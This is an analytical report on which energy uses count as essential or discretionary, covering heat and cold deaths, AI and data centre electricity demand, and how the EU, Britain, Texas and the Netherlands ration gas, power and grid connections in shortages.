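Expensive heating could kill people because they turn the heating down, or because they pay the bill and spend less on food and medicine. Deaths from causes unrelated to cold didn't rise with heating prices, so Chirakijja and colleagues think colder homes matter more than reduced spending. Their method can't separate the effects in homes from those in workplaces, or the effects of room heating from those of hot water.

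*Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate that heat killed about 50,400 people in 854 European cities between June and August 2026, with a likely range of 46,000 to 53,900. Nearly half of those who died were 85 or older, and only about 830 were aged 20 to 44. The researchers attribute 65% of the deaths to human-caused climate change.

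These cities contain only about 40% of the population of the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland (Beament, 2026, *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves*), so the full toll was higher. By comparison, heat killed an estimated 28,000 people in 2003 and 29,000 in 2022.

Doctors rarely record heat as the cause of death, so researchers have to estimate how many people it kills. Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A* that they can either count how many more people died than usual or model how deaths rise with temperature. For Germany, the two methods gave similar results. Official statistics showed 5,753 excess deaths in the worst week of June, while the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, used a model to attribute about 5,100 deaths to the heat at the end of that month.

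The German model's figure appears in 虎嗅网's *热浪威胁生命，欧洲为何仍在争论装不装空调？* (2026), a Chinese article on Europe's air conditioning debate. According to IEA figures in the article, 23% of European households had air conditioning in 2025, compared with 90% in the United States. The article also cites a study in *The Lancet* that estimated air conditioning prevented about 195,000 heat deaths among people over 65 worldwide in 2019.

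Air conditioning seems to have prevented three quarters of heat deaths on hot days in America, but Barnes and colleagues didn't test whether it would have done the same in Europe. Many homes in southern Europe already have air conditioning, and the region still had the highest death rate because it was hottest there. Their model relies on past relationships between temperature and deaths, so it probably misses much of the benefit of recently bought air conditioners.

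Transport saves lives by getting people to hospital and delivering food and medicine. But road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and exhaust fumes shorten many more lives. Walking and cycling improve health and need no fuel. The health evidence supports ensuring that everyone can reach a doctor and a food shop, but it doesn't justify any particular amount of driving.

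### The economic test: income elasticity

Economists look at what people buy instead of asking what they ought to need. Income elasticity measures how strongly spending on something responds to income:

income elasticity = percentage change in spending ÷ percentage change in income

If a family's income rises by 10% and its spending on heating rises by 5%, its income elasticity for heating is 0.5. Economists call a good a luxury if its elasticity is above 1, and a necessity if its elasticity is between 0 and 1, because it then takes a smaller share of the budget as people get richer.

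The table shows a hypothetical household whose income doubles. Home energy has an elasticity of 0.5 and flights have one of 1.5.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Home energy | $1,500 (3.8%) | $2,120 (2.7%) |
| Flights | $500 (1.3%) | $1,410 (1.8%) |

Both bills rise, but home energy takes a smaller share of income than before and flights take a larger one.

In a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, Yannick Oswald, Anne Owen and Julia Steinberger applied this test to 86 countries. They estimated how much energy people at each income level used, including the energy needed to produce the goods and services they bought. By this test, home energy was a necessity and much travel was a luxury. Spending tended to rise fastest with income on the goods that took the most energy. As a result, the poorer half of the people studied used less than 20% of the energy, less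 than the top 5% used.

These categories describe averages and depend on the country. Where only rich people own cars, petrol is a luxury. In much of the United States, poor people also need to drive to work, so petrol is closer to a necessity.

### The poor may go without what they need

Spending shows what people can afford, which may be less than they need. Air conditioning is the clearest example. In hot developing countries outside China, few households have it, and those that do are mostly better off. The economic test therefore makes it look like a luxury in the places where the health test makes it look most essential.

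The same can happen with heating in rich countries. Chirakijja and colleagues cite survey results showing that 8% of EU households couldn't keep their homes adequately warm in winter and 17% of American households spent more than a tenth of their income on home energy. They estimate that a 1% rise in home energy prices cuts energy use by 0.26%. If prices rose by 50%, a household would use about 10% less energy but still pay about 35% more, leaving it with a colder home and less money for everything else.

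The rise in winter deaths suggests that at least some households that cut their energy use gave up heating they needed. In data on energy use alone, that loss could look like a cut in discretionary use. Low consumption is therefore poor evidence of low need, which is a good reason not to rely on the economic test alone.

Decent living energy avoids this problem because it is based on what people should have rather than what they currently buy. But researchers have to choose what to include, and someone with a disability or serious illness may need much more than the average person.

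### People learn what counts as comfort

The sociologist Elizabeth Shove argues in *Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* (2003) that societies invent many of the standards that now feel natural. Engineers defined a comfortable indoor temperature, architects designed sealed buildings around it, and people who lived and worked there came to expect it. The daily shower replaced the weekly bath in a similar way.

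British homes, for example, averaged about 12°C in winter in 1970 and about 17 or 18°C by the early 2010s, according to government modelling. Central heating made warmer homes possible, and people then came to see cold bedrooms as a sign of hardship.

People can get clean using very different amounts of energy. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues allow each person 15 litres of hot water a day for washing, enough for one short shower. Heating that water takes about 0.6 kWh, whereas a hot bath takes 5 kWh by MacKay's estimate.

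Gordon Walker, Neil Simcock and Rosie Day (2016) studied how energy uses come to be seen as needs, using research on Britain's Minimum Income Standard, in which groups from the public discuss what a household must have for an acceptable life. The groups counted heating, lighting, cooking and washing as necessary, along with energy for televisions and computers. Their reasons included staying healthy, keeping in touch with friends and helping children at school.

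The list of essentials has grown. In 2008, the groups thought a home computer with an internet connection was essential only for some families with children. By 2010 they thought all working-age households needed one, and by 2014 they had added pensioners. Employers, schools and public offices had moved their services online, so people without a connection could no longer take part in ordinary life.

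According to Walker and colleagues, if the minimum rises with public expectations, meeting everyone's needs will take more and more energy, but if officials freeze it, poor people will fall behind the society they live in.

Expectations about cooling still differ widely. According to the Chinese article, 78% of respondents to a French poll in June 2026 considered air conditioning bad for the environment, while nearly every home in the United States has it. Air conditioners also release heat outdoors, which can make a dense city hotter for people who don't have one. This conflicts somewhat with Rao and Min's rule that an essential item must not stop others from meeting their needs.

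The argument that needs are partly social is convincing for standards such as a steady 22°C or a daily hot bath. It is much weaker for extreme heat and cold, because no social change would make a 35°C bedroom safe for a frail 85-year-old. The World Health Organization recommends an indoor temperature of at least 18°C in cold weather, a minimum that doesn't depend on local habits. Societies have a good deal of choice above that minimum.

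Most of this is consistent with Doyal and Gough's theory. British pensioners need to take part in society today, as they did in 1970, but they now need an internet connection to do it. Governments can also reduce the energy required to meet such needs. If a town gets a reliable bus service, for example, some residents no longer need a car.

### Every sector mixes essential and discretionary use

The same equipment often serves both essential and discretionary purposes, so no sector or device falls entirely on one side.

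| Sector | Essential example | Discretionary example |
|---|---|---|
| Home heating | keeping an older person's living room at 18°C | heating a patio |
| Home cooling | cooling a bedroom during a deadly heatwave | keeping an empty house at 20°C |
| Transport | taking a patient to dialysis | flying abroad for a weekend's shopping |
| Services | running a hospital | lighting a casino |
| Food | growing wheat for bread | producing food that people throw away |

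Home heating can be partly essential and partly for comfort. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. If it is 5°C outside, heating a home to 21°C means maintaining a difference of 16 degrees, compared with 13 degrees for a home at 18°C. The last three degrees therefore account for about 19% of the heating energy. That extra warmth is mostly a comfort for healthy adults, but a baby or a sick person may need it, so meter readings alone can't show how much heating is essential.

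Everyone has to eat, but some of the energy used to produce food isn't essential. The supplement to the decent living study estimates that crops take 0.2 units of industrial energy for each unit of food energy, while beef takes 4.8, or 24 times as much. The study's model diet is about 93% plant-based, so much of the energy that rich countries use to raise cattle goes beyond what nutrition requires.

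An energy use can also become essential within hours. A family can do without an electric heater on a mild evening, but during the Texas blackout of February 2021, people froze to death in homes that had lost power.

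## Is the energy used by AI discretionary?

Most of the energy used by AI is discretionary, at least for now. People would still have warmth, food and medical care without chatbots, image generators and coding agents. A small part of AI's energy goes to work that protects life or health, but ordinary computing in data centres does much more of that work.

Discretionary energy isn't necessarily wasted. Holidays are discretionary too, and it would be odd to call all the fuel they take a waste.

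### The case that AI is discretionary

People managed without ChatGPT until OpenAI released it in November 2022. A chatbot outage lasting an afternoon annoys users or slows their work, whereas people died of cold when the power failed in Texas in February 2021. US officials also seem to treat computing as less essential than cooling. During a heatwave in July 2026, they told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators so that residents had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

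Much AI use is for leisure or curiosity, and some happens without users asking for it, such as the summaries search engines put above their results. But the fact that people didn't ask for a service is weak evidence that they don't need it. Few people ask their bank to check card payments for fraud, and most would be worse off if the bank stopped.

In June 2026, more than 520 organisations asked the US Congress to halt the approval and construction of new hyperscale data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They called the expansion of data centres "one of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation". Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organising director, wants time to consider "not how, but if this industry can operate in a responsible, sustainable manner". Rania Masri of the North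 Carolina Environmental Justice Network counted 20 local moratoriums in that state.

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause the building of new data centres nationwide. By then at least 11 states were considering similar policies, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article on Sanders's Senate website. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, supports a temporary pause to give states and utility regulators time to write protections. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 16 data centres worth a combined $64 billion in 2025, according to *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026).

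Some of the campaigners' numbers are doubtful. *Tell Congress* (2026), a letter from the climate group 350.org for supporters to send to their senators, puts US data centres' energy demand at 80 gigawatts now and 150 gigawatts by 2028. A steady 80 gigawatts would be 700 TWh a year, three times the IEA's estimate for 2025, so the figure must be some broad measure of capacity.

Most of these campaigners object mainly to higher bills, pollution, water use and large companies taking the profits, rather than to AI being unnecessary. Those objections would apply just as well to a new aluminium smelter. They would also be much weaker if data centres paid their full costs and ran on clean power, even if everything AI did were still a luxury.

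### The case that data centres are essential

ITIF points out that data centres hold bank transactions and government records as well as email and video. Hospitals and emergency services depend on them too. In July 2022, when temperatures in England first reached 40°C, cooling failed in two data centres belonging to Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust. Staff lost access to patient records, went back to paper and cancelled operations, and full recovery took weeks. In September 2025, a battery fire in a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public services offline.

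Cutting off such data centres would threaten people's health and livelihoods, but the computing that failed was ordinary record-keeping. AI uses roughly a third of data centre electricity, and the argument that hospitals and payments depend on data centres applies mostly to the other two thirds.

Some uses of AI are also essential. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who worked without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Google uses AI to forecast floods and weather. Its GraphCast model produces a ten-day world forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, which otherwise takes hours on a supercomputer.

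These examples are better evidence that AI is useful than that it needs all the electricity it uses, because they require so little of it. Medical work done with chatbots can also use little computing. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, matched work conversations to occupations and found that those involving pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those involving statistical assistants' tasks. A government could probably protect the essential uses of AI with a small fraction of the energy AI now uses.

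ITIF rejects the idea that data centres displace more valuable uses of electricity. It argues that high electricity use is a problem only if it causes a specific harm, such as higher bills or blackouts, and that complaints about total use are often really complaints about AI. ITIF wants the US government to develop measures of energy efficiency, such as the number of tokens a model produces per joule.

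Unlike totals, such measures would show whether consumption is rising because of more work or worse efficiency. They wouldn't show whether the work was worth doing, because the same model uses as much energy to produce a thousand tokens of spam as a thousand tokens of medical advice.

ITIF argues that data centres can be more flexible than homes. This implies that much of the centres' work can wait, which also weakens the case that AI is essential.

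Economists would rather judge a use of energy by what people would give up to keep the service it provides. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that the average American user would want about $98 to go without generative AI for a month, which came to $97 billion a year for all users. OpenAI likewise argues that personal use of ChatGPT creates value that isn't counted in GDP, since most people pay little or nothing for it.

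By this standard, ordinary chat is a good use of energy. Asking twenty questions and generating one image a day uses about 13 kWh a year, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That much electricity costs an American household a couple of dollars.

But willingness to pay measures value rather than need, and it depends on how much money people have. A rich person might pay more to keep a chatbot than a poor person can pay to keep a bedroom warm. In his argument about subsistence and luxury, Shue warned against letting willingness to pay decide who gets energy.

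### Altman's comparison with a human being

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different defence in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). He accepted that concern about AI's electricity use was "fair" and called for a quick move to nuclear, wind or solar power. But he argued that critics count the energy used to train a model and ignore the equivalent for people. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing 20 years of food and the evolution of the species. Altman thinks the fair comparison is between a trained model and a person answering the same question, and that AI has "probably" caught up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, 2026).

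The arithmetic mostly supports Altman on short questions. A person gets about 2.5 kWh of energy a day from food, so the body runs at roughly 100 watts. At that rate it uses 0.34 Wh, Altman's figure for a ChatGPT query, in 12 seconds, which is less time than a person needs to answer most questions worth asking.

Training Grok 4 took about 310 million kWh, enough to feed some 17,000 people from birth to the age of 20, at about 18,000 kWh of food each. Millions of people can use the trained model, so the training energy per user is small.

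None of this shows that AI saves energy. A person who asks ChatGPT for an answer eats as much as one who works it out alone, so the electricity is used in addition to the energy in the food. Altman's comparison would measure a saving only if using AI led to there being fewer people.

Wong (2026), a writer at The Atlantic, objects to the comparison itself in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*. Wong grants that AI tools may serve people, but writes that "to put them on the same plane as organic life is sad". The distinction also matters for deciding which energy use is essential. Feeding a child is clearly an essential use, while training a model is essential only if people need what the model does.

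### What people use AI for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the largest studies of AI use. Both companies use software to sort samples of conversations by purpose.

| Product and period | Work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2024 | 47% | 53% |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 27% | 73% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | about 46% | 35% personal, 19% coursework |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | about 46% | 42% personal, 12% coursework |

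The ChatGPT figures are from Gizmodo's account of an OpenAI study. The Claude figures are from a March report by Anthropic (2026), which attributes part of the change to student holidays and an influx of casual users. The work shares for Claude are what remains after subtracting personal use and coursework.

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. Outside work, people mostly ask for information or explanations. At work, they are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something, such as edited text or code. An earlier OpenAI study classed only 11% of use as "expressing", which includes personal reflection and play, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals biggest-ever study of how people are using ChatGPT*. So most personal use isn't play in any obvious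 sense.

Anthropic's June report shows that AI use closely follows the working week. Personal use accounts for about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical issues, investments and emotional problems. Recipe requests peak at 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. More than 80% of conversations that produce recipes, creative writing or personal guidance are for personal use.

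### Why usage studies can't settle whether people need AI

**A use's share of messages can differ greatly from its share of energy.** Multimedia (which includes making and analysing images) accounts for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages and is the fastest-growing use. If each of those messages took 1.2 Wh, the typical figure for making an image, and every other message took 0.34 Wh, multimedia would use about 23% of the energy. The difference is much larger for agents. If one request in a hundred were a coding-agent task at 150 Wh and the rest were short answers, that one request would use over 80% of the electricity.

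Anthropic found that, among ordinary work conversations, those in which people build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Personal use could therefore account for most messages but much less than half of the energy.

Classifying AI use as work or personal doesn't show how much someone needs it. Anthropic would count a marketing department's slide deck as work and a midnight question about whether a child's symptoms are dangerous as personal, even though the department can do without another deck and the question may be urgent. Anthropic also found that people in better-paid occupations use more tokens, which suggests that heavy use often has commercial value, but wages are a poor guide to need as well.

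**The studies don't show what people would do without AI.** Someone who asks for a recipe could open a cookbook instead. The same answer about symptoms could be a convenience for a user who can call a doctor and the only available advice for one who can't.

**Much AI use is missing from the data.** OpenAI's *Signals individual data* runs to September 2026 but covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use. Neither company's study covers the AI in search results, social media feeds or advertising.

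### How US data centre use compares with decent living energy

American data centres used 540 kWh per person in 2024, or 1.9 gigajoules (GJ). That is about an eighth of the 15.3 GJ that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate a person needs each year for a decent life, and about five times what they allow for data centres and communication networks combined.

| | GJ per person per year |
|---|---|
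| Decent living allowance for networks and data centres | 0.35–0.39 |
| US data centres, 2024 | 1.9 |
| US data centres, AI only, 2025 (rough) | 0.6–0.7 |
| World data centres, 2025 | 0.2 |
| Twenty chatbot questions and an image a day | 0.05 |

The last row, which includes a share of the energy for developing the model, suggests that chatbots could become essential, as home internet connections did in Britain, without needing much energy. If a benefits office closed its telephone line and left only a chatbot, its clients would need the chatbot. Guaranteeing everyone that kind of access would add about 0.3% to the decent living budget.

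The other 1.5 GJ or so of American data centre use can't all be counted as discretionary. Some of it serves users abroad, and some belongs under other headings in the decent living budget, such as hospital patient records, which are part of health care. The allowance also predates ChatGPT and assumes the best technology of 2050.

If data centres are a luxury because they exceed their minimum energy allowance, then so is most American driving. Driving exceeds its own allowance by about 30 times as many gigajoules as data centres do.

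### Does AI save more energy than it uses?

AI companies and their supporters often argue that AI will save at least as much energy as it uses by making everything else more efficient. The IEA estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, roughly three times what it expects all data centres to use. But faster economic growth from AI could increase energy use enough to offset some or all of that saving.

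These estimates can be combined into a rough balance. The growth row is the IEA's estimate of 1% to 4% applied to the 470 EJ of final energy the world used in 2025. The data centre row is based on the assumption that AI uses half of the 1,200 TWh in the Base Case.

| Effect in 2035 | EJ |
|---|---|
| Energy that AI could save | −13 |
| Extra demand from faster growth | +5 to +19 |
| Electricity for AI in data centres | +2 |
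| Net change | −6 to +8 |

AI could therefore lower or raise the world's energy use, and its own electricity use is the smallest of the effects. The range does not reflect that the savings depend on companies overcoming practical obstacles. The IEA also found that less than half of the world's energy demand is in places with policies to promote AI in energy. The economic growth that could raise energy use does not need such policies, but the IEA expects most of that growth in rich countries and in office-based services, which need relatively little energy per dollar of output.

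Many of the applications behind the IEA's savings need only small, specialised models. For example, the delivery company UPS shortened its drivers' routes with software called ORION years before ChatGPT, and He and colleagues cite a saving of 8% to 10%. Savings like these shouldn't be credited to chatbots and video generators, even if the same industry sells both kinds of software.

#### Savings and rebound in American workplaces

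A July 2026 study by He and colleagues projects a net increase of 2.16 quads in US energy use at full adoption. It also suggests why faster work often saves little energy. An office worker who finishes a report in half the time doesn't halve the office's heating or lighting. Energy use falls only if the company also closes floors or shortens its opening hours.

AI can save fuel directly in factories and freight, but it also lowers costs, which encourages more activity. The savings disappear once activity grows by about 18% to 27%, depending on the sector. Researchers ran their model 10,000 times with different assumptions. Energy use rose in industry and transport in over 99% of the runs and fell in commercial buildings in 88%. The researchers warn against reading these percentages as probabilities, because they describe how the results respond to assumptions the researchers chose.

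A more cautious treatment of rebound halves the total increase to about 1.1 quads. At a quarter of full adoption, the increase is about 0.54 quads, less than the 0.76 quads that US data centres used in 2025. By the study's measure, observed use of AI is still below 1% in industry and transport, so nearly all of the projected increase in those sectors has yet to happen.

#### A climate model that finds a net harm

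*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, August 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known model in which the economy causes warming and warming damages the economy. In their version of the model, AI uses energy, speeds up growth, makes other activities cleaner and helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings.

They then compared two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, so income per person grows by 2.1% a year late in the century instead of slowing to 1.8%. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% a year. Climate policy stays weak in both, with a carbon price that started at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year.

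| In 2100, with weak climate policy | No AI | Like earlier computing | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly emissions (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by a larger economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Extra warming | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |

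The added emissions exceed the net rise in emissions because AI also makes other activities cleaner. To cancel out its own effect, AI would have to cut the world economy's emissions per dollar by about 28% in the milder scenario and 90% in the other.

Although this finding shows harm to the climate, people in both futures keep at least three quarters of AI's economic gains after paying for the damage. With the model's optimal carbon tax, they lose only 3.6% of the gains in the milder future and 1.1% in the faster one, so the result supports climate policy as much as it supports the case against AI.

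The model's estimates of emissions from computing look too high. The IEA expects all data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, and the model's milder scenario has AI computing causing 28 times that in 2100. Ye and colleagues don't model the energy sector separately and assume that AI equipment stays carbon-intensive, so their figures could be badly wrong if solar or nuclear power becomes cheap. The effect of a larger economy is more plausible, and any technology that made the world much richer while it still burned fossil fuels would have the same effect.

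### Average use and the next unit of use

Arguments about which energy uses are essential often compare one sector's most important use with another's least important. A defender of data centres compares storing hospital records with running patio heaters, and a critic compares heating a child's bedroom with generating a joke video. It is fairer to compare the uses each sector would add if it had slightly more energy, or give up if it had slightly less.

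Lowering the temperature in American homes from 21°C to 18°C would save about 0.75 quads if it averaged 5°C outside, which is almost exactly what all the country's data centres use. Some residents need that warmth, but much of American home heating is no more essential than using a chatbot.

The most essential uses of data centres, such as payments and patient records, mostly have the electricity they need already. AI-focused data centres accounted for about three quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity demand in 2025, and much of the new demand comes from energy-intensive uses such as video and agents. The next terawatt-hour is therefore more likely to be discretionary than the average one. It could still be valuable, since companies pay a lot for coding agents.

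A single extra prompt adds slightly less energy use than the average prompt, because the idle machines would be running anyway, and it adds nothing to the energy used for training. But if millions of people send more prompts at the busiest hour, operators have to buy more servers, which then sit half-idle at night, so each extra prompt could use more energy than the average.

A halt to construction would block only new data centres. Existing ones would keep running, which answers the objection that campaigners want to switch off hospitals. But a halt wouldn't reserve the remaining space for essential work. Operators would presumably rent it to whoever paid most, and a hospital that needed more servers might have to outbid an AI company.

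## Who loses power first when there is not enough?

Data centres seldom have a legal claim to energy ahead of homes, and under some recent rules, large new ones can face cuts that homes don't. EU countries give households high priority for gas, but homes don't always have such protection. In a serious electricity shortage, British and Texan utilities would cut off power to homes in turns.

| Place | What is scarce | Homes | Data centres |
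|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Gas | Protected | No category of their own |
| Britain | Electricity | Cut in turns | Cut in turns, with a few exceptions |
| Texas | Electricity | Cut in turns | Large new ones must be ready to disconnect or run their own generators |
| Netherlands | Grid connections | Priority as a basic need | No category of their own |
| Ireland | Grid connections | Outside the data centre policy | Large ones must bring new power supplies |

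### Gas in the EU: households come first

*Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017) is meant to keep gas flowing in severe weather or a supply crisis, above all to "protected customers". These include every household on a gas distribution network. Each country can add small and medium-sized businesses and essential social services, such as health care, policing and schools, as long as these additions together use no more than a fifth of its gas. It can also add district heating plants that can't switch to another fuel, but only for the heat they supply to these customers.

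Gas companies must be able to supply protected customers through a week of extreme cold of the kind expected once in 20 years. They must also be able to do so through 30 days of exceptionally high demand, and through 30 days of an average winter without the country's largest piece of gas infrastructure.

A narrower group of customers is entitled to gas from abroad. If a country can't supply its households, hospitals and emergency services, a connected neighbour has to send gas, even if that means cutting off its own factories. Schools and small businesses aren't in this group.

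Households have this priority partly because gas is harder to restore than electricity. Engineers can turn a street's electricity back on with a switch, but after a gas failure they have to visit each home to check that no boiler leaks when the gas returns.

The regulation has no category for data centres. A large commercial data centre that burns gas in its own generators is neither a household nor a small business, so it would normally lose its gas supply before homes did. A data centre that buys electricity from the grid has some indirect protection, because governments may put critical gas-fired power stations ahead of certain protected customers to prevent a blackout.

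### Electricity in Britain: homes take turns

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), revised in April, is Britain's plan for a long electricity shortage. Network companies divide their customers into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and would disconnect the blocks in turn for about three hours at a time. If a mild shortage required disconnecting two blocks each evening, a home would lose power once every nine evenings. If nine blocks had to be off at any one time, around the clock, homes would be without power half the time.

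Sites on a protected list stay connected. The code sorts them into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Why they keep their power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power stations, gas terminals | Cutting them would worsen the shortage |
| 1 | Hospitals with emergency and intensive care | Lives would soon be at risk |
| 2 | Emergency control rooms, waterworks, major airports, some data centres | Public health, essential services or national security would suffer |
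| 3 | Steel, glass, paper and ceramics plants | Repeated cuts would cause costly damage or long stoppages |

Data centres qualify for Tier 2 only if they are "vital to the operation of Essential Services". The operator needs a letter of support from the government's technology department and must show either that it can't install backup generators or that generators alone wouldn't keep the essential service running. Most large data centres already have generators, so they would probably fail this test and lose power when their turn comes in the rota.

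Even a protected site has to cut its electricity use to what its critical function needs. A data centre that ran hospital records and also rented out AI servers would presumably have to switch off the AI servers.

No home is on the protected list. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* says the rota includes even people on the Priority Services Register, which is for customers who need extra help, for example because they are elderly or ill. It advises anyone who relies on powered medical equipment to make a plan with their health-care provider. A glassworks could therefore keep its electricity while someone down the road with a breathing machine lost theirs. This is hard to defend on grounds of need, but it happens because companies can switch off a whole street far more easily than every house in it except one.

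The government can also order businesses to reduce their consumption by a set percentage. According to the code, legal limits on households are impractical to enforce, so a data centre could face restrictions that homes do not, even though both are in the rota.

### The Texas blackout of February 2021

Utilities can rotate outages only if there are enough customers to take turns. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas pushed up demand for heating while it froze power plants, gas wells and pipelines. Early on 15 February, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to start cutting off customers. The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts, more than any American grid operator had ever ordered. According to federal regulators, ERCOT came within five minutes of the whole grid collapsing.

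The utilities cut power circuit by circuit. They spared circuits that served hospitals, fire stations or waterworks, and kept others on so that they could be disconnected automatically if the grid became unstable again. ERCOT needed such a large cut that nearly all the remaining circuits had to stay off, so the utilities could barely rotate the outages. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for up to four days.

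Some empty office towers in Houston and Austin stayed lit all night because they shared circuits with critical customers. Elsewhere, utilities cut power to gas wells and compressors whose owners had never registered them as critical. Power stations then received even less gas, which worsened the power shortage.

The Texas health department eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from exposure to cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning, in road crashes or because their medical equipment stopped. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978.

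The counts differ because the health department included only deaths that officials could link to the storm. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths that week with the number normally expected, so its estimate includes people who died after the cold worsened their heart or lung disease. BuzzFeed News also had to allow for deaths from COVID-19, which partly explains its wide range. The true toll was very probably higher than 246, since death certificates often omit cold as a contributing cause.

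### What Senate Bill 6 changed

Texas had few large AI data centres in 2021, so they had little to do with the blackout. By 2025 developers were planning many, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which gives ERCOT new powers over large customers.

Utilities must be able to disconnect customers who joined the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025 whenever ERCOT orders general power cuts. The law exempts critical gas facilities and industrial customers whose own premises would become dangerous without power. A data centre that stores hospital records wouldn't normally qualify, because the danger would be at the hospital.

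If a large customer has backup generators that cover at least half its demand, ERCOT can order it to start them or reduce its electricity use. ERCOT must first use nearly all the emergency grid services it buys on the market. The rule applies to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, which must still meet pollution limits.

ERCOT must also pay large customers who volunteer to cut their use before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers who already cut back when prices rise can't take part.

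Utility Dive describes the customers who must accept power cuts as "large, non-critical". Under the law, an AI company and a payments company of the same size face the same rules, regardless of what their computers do.

Senate Bill 6 would help homes less than it seems to. Suppose the 2021 shortage happened again after data centres had added 5,000 megawatts of demand. Disconnecting them all would only remove the demand they had added, so utilities would still have to cut 20,000 megawatts from everyone else. Homes would be better off only if the data centres had also brought new power plants that kept working in the cold.

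### The first test in Texas

Texas applies stricter terms to a data centre that shares a grid connection with an existing power plant. When ERCOT declares an emergency, the data centre must stop drawing power completely within 30 minutes, without compensation, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The law firm's article describes the first case under these rules, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas decided in July 2026.

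The case concerned a 260-megawatt AI data centre, planned in partnership with Google, that would share a connection with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. A second data centre on the same connection was already required to cut its use by 265.5 megawatts in an emergency. ERCOT wanted both data centres to disconnect, a total cut of 525.5 megawatts. That was nearly twice the wind farm's maximum output, and the developers called it double-counting.

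The commission sided with ERCOT. If the wind farm was producing 200 megawatts and only one data centre shut down, the other could use all 200 and none would reach the grid. ERCOT also feared that developers would pair huge data centres with small generators to protect most of their demand from cuts. The only concession the developers won was at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

The order could become a template for similar projects, according to Wilden (2026) in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*. But it isn't permanent, because the commission has to review the conditions within three to five years.

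On 3 August, Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect, after some had failed to answer a survey about their water and power use. The queue had reached 474 gigawatts (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). That is more than five times Texas's record peak demand, set in 2023, and much of it will surely never be built. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection studies and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

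In September, the commission adopted less strict connection standards than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power. Texas has been firmer about disconnecting data centres in an emergency than about charging them to join the queue for a grid connection.

### The Netherlands: connections by social need

Much of the Dutch electricity network is full at busy times, so thousands of customers are waiting for new or larger connections. The Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch regulator, lets some of them go ahead of others. A court ruled in March 2025 that ACM could set priorities but had to justify them properly, which it hadn't done in its first list. A new list took effect on 31 December 2025. ACM's Wilko Wolbers explains it in *Warmte en prioriteringskader* (2026), a presentation to the heating industry.

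1. **Customers who relieve congestion.** A large battery, for example, can qualify if it frees space on the network without causing congestion elsewhere.
2. **Safety.** This includes hospitals, family doctors, the police, defence, drinking water and flood control.
3. **Basic needs.** This covers housing, schools, public transport, heating, telecoms and waste collection. A family that needs a larger connection for a heat pump belongs here.

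Among customers that relieve congestion, network companies serve the most effective first. In the other two groups, they serve customers in order of application. Since July 2026, large and small customers have been in one queue, so a hospital now competes with small users as well as other large ones.

Wolbers's summary of the list does not include data centres. This may be because one of ACM's criteria is whether an activity has to take place in the Netherlands or could happen elsewhere in the EU. Unlike a school, which has to be near its pupils, a server in Germany can answer a Dutch user's question.

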